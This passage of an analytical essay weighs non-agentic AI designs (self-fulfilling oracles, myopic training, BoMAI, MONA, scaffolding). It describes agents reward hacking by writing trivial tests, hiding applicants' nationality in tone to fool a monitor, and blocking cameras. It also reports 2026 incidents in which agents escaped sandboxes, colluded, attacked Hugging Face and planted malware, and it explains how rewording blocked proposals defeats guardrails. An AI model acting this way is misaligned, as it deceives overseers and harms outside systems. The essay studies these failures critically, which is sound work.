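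At the bank, the least harmful accurate forecast is clearly 10%, but people often disagree about which outcome is harmful. Suppose undecided voters tend to back whoever is ahead, so that a forecast giving the governing party either a 40% or a 60% chance of winning would be accurate if published. Whoever writes the criterion for choosing between these forecasts can favour one party without publishing a false number. An audit could confirm that the software followed the criterion, but not that the criterion was fair. Bengio and colleagues leave it to people to specify the harm, which they call a "normative decision". They say a specification able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, though they think their design can work with an imperfect one.

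Heitzig argues that choosing among self-fulfilling answers is an act, and proposes an oracle meant to avoid that choice. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Answers of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true, because investors and staff would respond to them. Heitzig's oracle would report a set of probabilities. It starts with the chance of success if it gave no answer, 40% in the example, and adds the chance if people acted on that figure, about 31%. It keeps adding the probabilities that would result if people acted on any part of the set, until there are no new ones. People can then act on any part of the set, and the resulting probability will still be in it.

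This procedure gives a set that runs from 10% to about 26%, with scattered values up to 40%. A more even-handed rule, which has to include every self-fulfilling answer, gives the whole range from 10% to 90%. Heitzig calls the choice between the two rules "a real modelling decision". By his formula, a founder has about a 22% chance of success after receiving the narrower answer and about a 41% chance after receiving the wider one.

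Somebody therefore still steers the outcome, even when the oracle reports a set. Heitzig's approach has the advantage that people can choose a rule before they know the question, which makes it harder to target a particular company or election. But its answers may be too wide to be of much use. Like Bengio and colleagues' design, it also depends on knowing how people would react to unreleased answers, which is hard in practice because only the released answer can be checked against what happens.

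### Honest mistakes remain

All these remedies address instrumental harm, either by reducing what an oracle can gain from a misleading answer or by limiting its means of giving one. None of them makes an oracle better informed. The remedies that work through the score also assume that the oracle pursues that score.

Suppose engineers ask an honest oracle whether a dam will survive the spring flood. The records contain no flood of that size, so the oracle puts the chance of failure at 1%, when an expert with better data would say 30%. A counterfactual oracle would give the same 1%, because hiding the answer doesn't improve the records. An oracle asked a conditional question might say 1% with the reservoir full and slightly less with it half empty, which would give the engineers little reason to drain it. The 1% estimate would also pass the test for an answer that stays accurate once people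 have read it, as long as the engineers' reaction doesn't change the oracle's estimate.

Some of the designs would even make the mistake harder to notice. A low-bandwidth oracle would answer only "yes", without any reasoning for the engineers to check. Two competing predictors that had learned from the same records would both predict 1%, and the engineers might take their agreement as confirmation and not evacuate the people downstream.

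## Myopic systems that ignore later consequences

An oracle whose only objective is to answer the current question well gains nothing from getting easier questions next month or staying in use longer. Myopic designs apply the same restriction to systems that also take actions. They are appealing because gaining power and resisting shutdown usually require a sacrifice now for a benefit later.

A share-trading program that counts only today's profit has no reason to break into a second computer if doing so would take all morning and it could recover the lost profit only by trading faster in later weeks. It also has no reason to resist being switched off tonight, because it would lose only what it would have earned from tomorrow onwards. This depends on when the counted period ends, though. If its owner tries to switch it off at noon and counts the profit at midnight, the program has half a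 day's earnings to protect.

Suppose an agent acts for two steps and can use the first to tamper with the sensor that will measure its work. Tampering lowers its reward by 0.1 on the first step and raises it by 1 on the second. If training adds up both rewards, tampering gains the agent 0.9 overall, so it learns to tamper. Myopic training counts only the immediate loss of 0.1, so it doesn't teach the agent to tamper.

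Merely discounting the future would be less reliable. With a discount factor γ, the tampering is worth −0.1 + γ, which is positive whenever γ is above 0.1. If the prize were 1,000 instead of 1, any γ above 0.0001 would make the tampering worthwhile. Removing the motive for a prize of any size requires either a γ of zero or a fixed horizon beyond which nothing counts.

### Why myopic training may not produce a myopic system

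These sums describe what training rewards, but the trained system may have other aims. In their blog post *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah point out that language models learn to predict only the next fragment of text, yet they write coherent paragraphs. The models imitate people who planned ahead, and any long-term aims they pick up this way could survive later training that is entirely myopic.

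The post also describes a system that reasons about its own situation while it works and picks an action that commits its later selves to its goals. Myopic training wouldn't reward this, but it might not prevent it either, because systems that otherwise perform well may also reason this way.

Training can remove a long-term aim only if the aim lowers the system's reward during training. In one experiment with MONA, the method the post introduces, researchers started with a network that always tampered with a camera. Myopic training taught it to stop because each act of tampering lowered its score. Deceptive alignment could survive such training because the hidden aim doesn't lower the reward.

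### A myopic agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) set out to prove that a myopic agent can be highly intelligent without seeking power over the outside world. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. BoMAI chooses its text to maximise the total reward for the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps receive zero reward.

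BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then the episode's rewards are fixed, so power outside the room can't increase them. BoMAI could still plan over many steps within the room.

The argument has a gap, because BoMAI has to learn how the world works and might learn it wrongly. It could learn a model in which its reward is whatever number the computer's memory finally holds, rather than the number the operator typed. Both models fit all of its experience if nobody has ever altered the memory. Under the first model, BoMAI would get more reward by tricking the operator into starting some process outside that later changes the stored number. It would then have an incentive to affect the outside world even though it maximises only the present episode's reward.

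Cohen and colleagues respond by making BoMAI favour theories of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory's initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory it uses and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a theory that needs ten more units of memory than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight, other things being equal. A theory in which outside events affect the current rewards should need extra memory, because it has to keep track of those events during the episode.

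They prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless theories approaches 1. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over for some episodes while it is learning. Both results assume that the true theory is among those BoMAI considers. The safety result also assumes that every sufficiently accurate harmful theory needs more memory than the true one. The evidence for this memory assumption is indirect. Among successful game-playing programs, those built for larger environments used more memory.

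Nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the whole world many times over. The proof also covers only its eventual behaviour, but Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it would be safe earlier too. They argue that it would learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it learned enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

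A strictly myopic agent has another problem, which is that it won't start a long job. Writing a program's tests earns nothing if the reward comes only when the program works. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a remedy called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer, who may be a person or another AI system, judges how useful each action looks for the rest of the job. The training rule is to choose the action with the highest value of:

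immediate reward + approval

Later rewards don't count. The overseer may consult the agent's explanation, a forecast or even a whole research project, but must not wait to see what the action leads to.

The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score through a strategy that its designers wouldn't want and that needs at least two steps to work. In the sensor example, an overseer who doesn't understand the tampering sees a pointless action and gives it no approval. The action's reward stays at −0.1, so the agent doesn't learn to tamper, even if nobody detects the tampering.

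If the overseer mistakes the tampering for useful maintenance and gives it an approval of 0.3, the tampering is worth 0.2, which is better than doing nothing. But if the agent can also do honest work worth 0.5, it will choose tampering only if the approval for tampering is above 0.6. The overseer can therefore make moderate mistakes safely, as long as honest work still scores higher.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove a general result about what an agent has an incentive to control, which they define as anything through which its action can affect a reward that training counts. Under ordinary training, this includes every later state of the world and every later reward, but under MONA it includes only the present state, the immediate reward and its overseer's approval. A MONA agent therefore still has an incentive to influence its overseer.

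### Three test environments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments where cheating was possible. Both methods received the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards affected the training of earlier steps.

In the first environment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned credit for valid, correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. The researchers told the model to program badly, so that training would have something to improve. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote ten identical tests that used an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Its measured reward was lower than the ordinary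 agent's, but its programs did better on tests that neither agent had seen.

This result is partly due to the overseer. In the podcast interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025), Daniel Filan pointed out to Lindner, one of the researchers, that a trivial test can be perfectly correct, so myopic training on correctness alone would not discourage trivial tests. Lindner agreed, and thought that the model grading the tests probably also favoured thorough ones. The team did not try grading on correctness alone.

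In the second environment, a model summarised loan applications and then accepted or rejected each one based on its summary. In the invented data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while their cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. Each right decision earned 1 point and each wrong one lost 1 point, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 points per decision.

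The ordinary agent scored close to the maximum of 1, while the monitor penalised almost nothing. The agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. Its summary for one Welsh applicant mentioned "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but when the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it mentioned "very little disposable income". The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to its score.

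The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still concealed the information. The monitor therefore doesn't seem to explain the concealment. The researchers suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when a box goes in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in two boxes and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated exact rates from the data that the original team had released, and then ran a small experiment in which the overseer had to learn what to approve:

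| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

In the learned version, two simple statistical models estimated how likely each action was to belong to intended behaviour or to cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. The agent never cheated, but it usually failed at the task. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. The agent could barely push a box, so it had little chance to cheat, which makes the 0.0% in the last row much weaker evidence than the 0.0% above it.

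The researchers designed all three environments to make cheating easy to produce and observe. They also tried a fourth, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could earn more by taking turns winning at low prices. The ordinary agents sometimes tried this but never settled on it, so ordinary training doesn't always find a multi-step cheat that would earn more.

### When the overseer looks ahead badly

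Cheating can return under myopic training when approval is based on results rather than guesswork. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the loan applications by having a separate, unchanging model make the decision from each summary, and using the result as the approval for that summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the separate model responded to it.

Forecasts can cause the same problem. Suppose the overseer runs a prediction market on how well each loan decision will score. Traders may notice the hidden signal and bet on a high score, and the overseer then approves the summary without knowing why the forecast is high.

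Filan asked Lindner about a related objection from the researcher Richard Ngo. In the example, an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer imagines the finished book selling well. The overseer approves the paragraph without noticing that the book will be propaganda for AI. Lindner accepted that such a strategy could score best even under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it.

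Filan concluded that the danger arises when an overseer foresees that a plan will pay off but not that it will do so by cheating. An overseer who didn't foresee the payoff, or who also foresaw the cheating, would not approve the plan. Lindner expected this mistake to be rare when a person thinks a step through, but agreed that a prediction market could make it. Someone could also make it by approving a new company for its high projected profits without asking where they will come from.

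### Cheating within a step, and longer horizons

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. The programming agents sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. The oracle that improves its score by causing a bank run also needs only one step, so myopic training wouldn't stop it.

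Developers therefore have to keep each step, such as one message or one request to a website, short enough that an agent can't do unacceptable harm within it. But a more capable agent can do more with one message, and Farquhar and colleagues say that nobody knows how short a step would have to be for a system far beyond human ability.

The researchers also tested horizons between a single step and the whole episode. In Camera Dropbox, agents trained to look further ahead blocked the camera more often. Developers might still want long horizons, because agents trained with inaccurate approval needed them to do the task reliably. When the researchers changed the environment so that blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons became safe. In practice, developers won't know how many steps the shortest dangerous strategy takes.

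Even a correct estimate would not guarantee safety. An agent may take the first steps of a long cheat because they earn reward for other reasons, and then be close enough to the cheat's reward to pursue it deliberately. The horizon can also grow after training, for example when software calls a myopic model repeatedly and includes the model's earlier notes each time.

### What a short horizon gives up

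*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) proves how badly a limited horizon can hurt performance. In the proof, an agent faces a series of forks where one path leads to a reward and the other to nothing, but the reward is always one step beyond the agent's horizon. The agent has to choose by some rule of thumb, and if the rule favours the wrong path, it earns nothing. In a 100-step task, an agent that looks nine steps ahead could miss nine rewards this way, while one that looks ten steps ahead would collect them all.

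MONA replaces the rule of thumb with an overseer's approval, so an overseer who recognised the right path at each fork could lead the agent to all nine rewards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for an action equals the reward an expert could expect to earn after it, the trained agent will do at least as well as the expert. It can do better because judging an action is often easier than thinking of it. Lindner gave the example of recognising a student's research proposal as excellent without being able to come up with it.

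The agent can't learn a brilliant action that looks bad to its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make it difficult or impossible to learn a move like the Go program AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be excellent. Filan, who follows computer Go, disagreed about the example because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggested training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur to find out how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea, but a member of the MONA team wrote under the MONA post that the team's core members had moved on to other work.

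In 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still notice and correct most cheating. They intended MONA for systems whose cheating people could no longer detect.

### Late side effects

Suppose a water company uses a MONA agent to keep a reservoir free of algae. A copper treatment earns a reward of 1.0 for clear water this week, but the copper builds up in the sediment and kills the fish ten years later. Another treatment works slightly less well and earns 0.9. Killing the fish doesn't help the agent clear the water, so their deaths would be incidental harm. The agent will choose copper unless the overseer's approval is more than 0.1 higher for the other treatment.

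An overseer's ignorance therefore has opposite effects on the two kinds of harm. The machine is rewarded for tampering with a sensor only if the overseer approves, so an overseer who doesn't understand the tampering will usually prevent it. The machine is rewarded for the copper treatment unless the overseer objects, so an overseer who doesn't understand the treatment will let it through. MONA can stop a scheme without anyone detecting it, but it can't stop a side effect that nobody has foreseen, so preventing side effects depends on how well people check what the machine proposes.

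With a longer horizon, ordinary training would teach the agent to avoid copper only if it covered the full ten years, perhaps in a simulation, and the reward counted the fish. But the company would probably measure the damage with instruments, and an agent that expected a penalty for high copper readings would have a reason to interfere with them, much as the agents in Camera Dropbox blocked the camera. The longer horizon would then reduce the risk of incidental harm but give the agent a motive for instrumental harm.

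The overseer could instead use a powerful forecasting system to look ten years ahead. This might reveal the copper problem, but it could also lead the overseer to approve a plan whose forecast looks good only because the agent will have moved the instruments. Forecasting the number of living fish, rather than the copper reading, would reduce this danger. Rejecting any plan whose success nobody can explain would also help, although the company would lose some good plans.

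BoMAI would also disregard the fish if the operator asked it for a treatment and carried the answer out of the room. Cohen and colleagues recognise that it has an incentive to give convincing answers rather than correct ones. They don't consider this dangerous, because people can discover the fault, learn from it and ask again. That view is reasonable for a faulty mathematical proof, but the water company would discover its mistake only after adding copper to the reservoir for ten years.

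## How agency returns when a tool is run in a loop

Developers call a program scaffolding when it calls a model repeatedly and gives it memory and tools. Scaffolding that shows a myopic model its earlier notes on each call can lengthen the model's horizon, and similar scaffolding can turn a model without goals into an agent. Scaffolding is therefore the main challenge to the fourth premise of the case for non-agentic AI, that a system without goals still has none when people use it.

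### From a text predictor to a fundraiser

Suppose a lifeboat charity has a language model that has only been pretrained. Given the first line of an appeal, the model continues it with the kind of letter charities send. Like the model that continued a courtier's plot, it would write the same words even if the charity never sent the letter.

The charity first adds a written goal, in a line above the appeal that describes the writer as a brilliant fundraiser who needs £50,000 for a new boat. The letters get better because the model predicts what a skilled person with that aim would write. But the aim belongs to a character in the text, so if the money arrived and nobody updated the line, the model would keep producing appeals for it.

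The charity then adds memory. The software saves the letters, the model's notes and the sums raised, and puts them at the top of each new request. A plan can now last longer than one call, because the model can end one call with a note to thank last year's donors and act on it in the next. The saved text also records results, so once it shows that the £50,000 has come in, the model predicts that the fundraiser will stop asking, and the system starts to behave as if it had wanted the money.

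The model next gets access to software tools: an email account, the donor database and a program that checks the bank balance. A person previously had to send every letter, but now the software sends whatever the model writes and adds the replies to its notes.

Finally, the software calls the model repeatedly. It asks for many drafts, tries each on a few donors, and uses the one that raises the most money as the pattern for the next batch. The system now selects its outputs for their effects. It would also do so without the trials if the software asked the model to predict how much each draft would raise and sent the one with the highest prediction. The model would still act only as a predictor, while the software chose which draft to send.

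This selection can bring out behaviour that the model rarely shows. Suppose one draft in a hundred falsely claims that the lifeboat station will close on Friday, and that letters with this claim always raise the most money. If the charity sent a single draft, it would have a 1% chance of sending the lie. If the software tried 300 drafts, it would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one with the lie. If it did, it would use that letter as its template, even though the model would be no more dishonest than before.

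The lie is instrumental harm by Ward and colleagues' test, since it would serve no purpose if the money were guaranteed. Incidental harm was already possible, but it gets easier once the software has tools, because no person has to carry out the activity. The appeal might draw so many donors away from a local hospice that the hospice closes, without anyone at the charity making a decision. Terminal harm is the hardest to produce this way because the loop's only goal is the one that people wrote down. Either somebody must write a harmful goal, which is misuse, or a harmful goal must enter through the text. For example, the imitated fundraiser might write a note about making sure that nobody replaces it, and later calls might treat the note as part of the job.

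### Whether a tool would recommend the change

At the charity, people wrapped the tool in a loop, but Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a good enough planning tool would suggest this itself. The tool looks for the plan that makes the best use of whatever its owner controls, such as money, energy and influence. The owner also controls the tool, which may be more capable than anything else available. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter.

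Following a tool's plan might turn the tool into an agent, even if the plan doesn't mention this. The plan could be so complicated that the tool becomes an agent as a side effect, or it could involve copying the tool's software into another system. It could also result in people consulting the tool constantly and always following its advice.

One commenter objected that tools do nothing by default. The commenter argued that a tool asked to make a million paperclips and then stop won't create an agent that keeps making them, because that would disobey the instruction to stop. The reply was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop limits the tool but not the plan. Another commenter pointed out that the tool would have to know how its own software works and how people might modify it. The discussion did not settle how far the argument extends beyond toy examples.

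Armstrong argues persuasively that the best-scoring plan would be to turn the tool into an agent. A charity that asked for the fastest way to raise £50,000 might well be told to connect the model to its email account. But his conclusion that the tool is "motivated" to make people do this doesn't follow. Ranking plans by what would happen if people carried them out doesn't involve trying to get anyone to adopt the top one, and the owner can refuse it. Plans that disguise this step are more worrying because an owner might approve them without noticing. A gradual shift towards agency, which needs no plan at all, is also more worrying. One reader asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

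An oracle that only estimates whether statements are true is not exposed to this argument until somebody uses it to search for plans.

### Why people might prefer agents anyway

The tool's advice would hardly matter if people wanted agents anyway. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, expects that they will, because agents are worth more to their users and think better.

The commercial reason is partly speed. If human approval takes up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, faster software can at most double the system's speed. This limit matters more as software improves. For example, if a program takes nine minutes to do a job and a person takes one minute to approve it, making the program a hundred times faster makes the whole job only about nine times faster, and approval then takes up about 92% of the time. Gwern adds that advice is usually a substitute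 for what people want, as when a driver wants to reach a destination rather than know the best route there.

The second reason is that choosing actions helps a system learn. A medical trial that adjusts to its early results can often finish with a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need. A network can learn faster if it chooses which examples to study, how long to work on each question and which experiments to run. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose only to communicate, which makes it a tool, so it can match any tool where actions are useless and beat it where they help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and that it looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

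Gwern's argument compares the best possible systems, so it doesn't show which systems training will find or whether they are safe. Gwern also defines actions very broadly, including a network's choice of which part of an image to focus on. Such a choice can improve an answer without being intended to affect the world, but running experiments and acquiring data or computing power do affect it. Developers might therefore get some of the benefits Gwern describes without reintroducing the risk of instrumental harm.

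The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that people will build agents but disagrees about where their intelligence comes from. He thinks it is hard to find a better way to turn computing power into intelligence than training a model to predict a fixed set of data. He compares the resulting model to a forklift that does the heavy lifting. He estimates that 99.9% of the computing for a chatbot such as GPT-3.5 went into the predictor, and that a small amount of further training made it useful.

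That share describes an older generation of models. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 forum post, forecasts that training by reward will make up a sizable part of spending on computing in 2026 or 2027. A process that uses a small share of the computing can also create a large share of the danger. The lifeboat charity's loop needs almost no computing beyond the model's own, but it selects the lie.

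Others who expect agents to win think that a predictor at the core would make them much easier to align, because people can write the agent's goal in plain language, read its notes and correct both. Commenters on *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* recalled a 2017 thought experiment by Nate Soares, in which a machine told to fill a cauldron might go to absurd lengths, such as flooding the room, to make sure it was full. By 2023 chatbots understood that sort of request well, because they had learned from people how to use words. One commenter warned that this might be less reassuring than it looks, since a model that had learned deception from its training text might show only some of what it was doing.

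This hope also depends on how people use the predictor. Its supporters expect any goals the predictor imitates to have little influence unless the software keeps it playing one character for a whole task, which an agent's scaffolding usually does.

### Karnofsky's forecast after fourteen years

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that tool AI "ought to be our default picture" of how advanced AI would work. The leading AI companies have since set out to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists examples from 2025. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected the first agents to "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft devoted its developer conference to the "age of AI agents". By 2026, Anthropic was selling Claude Code, a programming assistant that can act autonomously while other software blocks dangerous actions, and OpenAI was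 deploying groups of agents that divide up a task and send each other messages.

The organisation METR measures how much AI systems can do on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person typically takes to do tasks that an AI model can complete half the time. The leading models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave estimates of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours.

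Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold a year before 2024. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

A time horizon measures a model's ability, not its goals. But a programming task that takes a person 12 hours involves many decisions, and a model that completes the task makes them without further human input. Karnofsky's forecast of what people would build has failed, and Gwern's has held up well.

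Karnofsky was partly right about the technology. A model fresh from pretraining is close to his idea of a tool, and the step that executes a plan is still separate enough for developers to switch it off. But developers now also train models to succeed at tasks, and switching off that step doesn't undo the training.

### Loops and rewards

An agent can therefore get its agency from the software around a model or from the training of the model itself. Gwern mentions YouTube's recommendation system as an example of the second. It used to predict which video a viewer would watch next, and the company later trained it by reward instead. Viewers would still have seen a list of suggestions, but training now favoured suggestions based on what they led to.

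The difference determines what people can fix by changing the software:

| System | What selects outputs for their effects | What switching off the loop does |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor that answers single questions | Nothing, if its training worked | There is no loop |
| Predictor in a loop | The software | Ends the selection |
| Reward-trained model that answers single questions | Its training | There is no loop, and the learned tendency remains |
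| Reward-trained model in a loop | Both | Stops the actions but leaves the learned tendency |

Most current agents belong in the last row, because their developers train them by reward and then run them in scaffolding. When such an agent misbehaves, the loop, the rewards and the text it learned to imitate are all possible causes.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 700 agents that should have worked separately had found a way to communicate, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning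 and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day attack that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns behind the attack. The agents cheated to earn a higher score, kept going when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Most of the agents had already cheated to get the answer they needed, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it.

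The attack on Hugging Face was a clear case of instrumental harm, because no one had told the agents to do it and it was useful to them only as a way of passing a test. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group, much as theorists had predicted that systems with very different goals would all seek resources. Others refused to take part. One agent recognised that its plan was unauthorised and paused, then went ahead when another agent, which had no authority to approve the plan, gave it permission.

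OpenAI also ran the test with the scaffolding that ChatGPT's customers get, meaning the software and instructions around the model. These protections, which it hadn't used in the original test, could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Scaffolding can evidently restrain a model as well as free it to act. But changing the scaffolding doesn't remove what a model has learned in training, and OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that the training had then reinforced it.

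The Hugging Face attack was the most serious of a series. In September OpenAI published six more cases, the first under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October its list had 19 cases, many of which the company had taken months to discover (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, a model doing research downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, and the AI system that graded its work marked some of the answers correct. Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks that when the scoring program fails to detect a cheat, training rewards it and makes the model more likely to cheat the same way again.

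In the latest of the 19 cases, a model that OpenAI was using as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of what it had found. A grader is supposed to be a tool, since its job is to read and judge work, but using this model as a grader evidently didn't make it a tool.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four similar incidents, in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In the case that worried the company most, a model planted malicious software in a public library of programs, and 15 outside systems installed it.

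Anthropic had said in July that these incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. It now thinks it relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It concludes instead that their reasoning was biased, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they pursued the task recklessly. In the most worrying case, stronger hints that the targets were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did little to change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped once it realised its surroundings were real, but when Anthropic reran it from the same point, it usually carried on.

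Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise or tried to hide what they had done. If that is right, a narrow task assigned by people was enough to lead to what the models did, without any hidden goal of harming anyone. The company found no single root cause. It did find examples of biased reasoning in reinforcement learning, but these did not become more common as training went on, so the rewards may not have taught the models to reason that way.

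Unauthorised actions also occurred without the faulty set-up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model still took actions online that nobody had authorised.

These incidents are strong evidence that the agents companies build today can cause instrumental harm while pursuing ordinary goals. They are much weaker evidence about a pure predictor in a loop, because none of the models was that kind of model. They also can't show how often agents misbehave in normal use. The most serious cases came from exercises in which developers had asked for hacking and turned off many of the usual safeguards.

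Researchers could learn more by running a model that has only been pretrained and a reward-trained version of it in the same scaffolding, on tasks where cheating is possible. The comparison would be fair only on tasks that both could do, because a pretrained model that never cheated might simply lack the skill.

### Putting a gate in the loop

Bengio and colleagues accept that people will want agents, and propose keeping the agency out of the network. Their design amounts to a gated scaffold. Ordinary code, which people can read and audit, pursues the goal. The Predictor, which has no preference about whether the goal is achieved, estimates the harm from each proposed action, and the guardrail blocks actions whose estimated harm is too high. In an example from *AI Safety*, the scaffold proposes installing a software update, and the Predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms before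 anything runs.

The Predictor's training might help it avoid being misled by an agent's written reasoning. When Anthropic tested new monitoring software on its own incidents, one type of monitor missed the most worrying case because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the targets were simulated. A Predictor that worked as intended would record "this is only a simulation" as something the agent had written, and would separately estimate whether it was true. Nobody has tested whether this works against an agent as capable as those in the 2026 incidents.

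Bengio and colleagues do not claim to have proved that a gated scaffold is safe, and they leave safety cases for such agents to future work. They also require agents to have a safe fallback for when the guardrail blocks an action. For example, stopping an update to a hospital's computers halfway through may leave them unusable.

The small risks of an agent's steps can add up, just as those of separate answers can. One remedy is to divide a fixed risk budget among the steps. Suppose the designers allow the log-odds of a disaster to rise by 1 in total, which would take a 1% risk to about 2.7%. If the agent takes 10,000 steps and their effects add up, each step may raise the log-odds by only 0.0001. The guardrail would have to detect a step that moved the risk from 1% to 1.0001%, which is far too small a change to expect any forecaster to detect.

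The loop also weakens the designers' case for the Predictor, which is that its training never searches for the rare pattern of errors that would let harm through. An agent that rewords a blocked proposal until it passes is carrying out that search, even if nobody intended it to. If the Predictor wrongly passed one harmful proposal in a thousand, and its errors were independent, an agent that tried a thousand versions would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

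The scaffold could limit this by ending a run after a few refusals. But at OpenAI, stuck agents passed what they had learned to others working on different tasks, so the scaffold would have to count refusals across all agents that could share notes, including through channels their developers didn't know about.

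## Catastrophe from acting on wrong or incomplete answers

Suppose a non-agentic design works as intended. The system has no goals, doesn't choose its answers for their effects, and isn't run in a loop that would give it goals from outside. People ask it questions and decide for themselves what to do. They can still be harmed in two ways: they may act in good faith on a faulty answer, or somebody may use the system to hurt them.

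### Three ways an answer can fail

Suppose an agriculture ministry asks the system which wheat to plant across a whole country. The system might wrongly answer that a variety resists a common fungus.

Or it might correctly report that the variety resists the fungus and yields a fifth more grain, but omit a danger that would have changed the decision. The plants are all genetically identical, so a single new disease could destroy the entire crop.

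The ministry might also get a correct and complete answer to the wrong question. It might ask which variety has the highest average yield, even though the country needs enough grain in its worst year.

Better data and more computing power would make false answers rarer, but wouldn't necessarily prevent omissions, because the system may have the relevant information and no reason to mention it. They also wouldn't help with a badly chosen question, since a more accurate answer would only make the ministry more confident in the wrong variety.

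Some of the best measurements of how common omissions are come from medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools on 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice, and on 1,000 variants of them. Depending on the system, following its advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the system left out something the patient needed. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark for clinical omissions, found a similar imbalance. On its scales, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for harm from omissions and 0.09 for harm from what it said.

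When a medical system omits a reminder about a necessary test, the patient is usually no worse off than if the doctor had never consulted it. Wu and colleagues found that doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following even the worst system. Acting on the wheat answer, however, creates the danger that the answer omits. The medical studies show that omissions are common, but not how often they are of this more dangerous kind.

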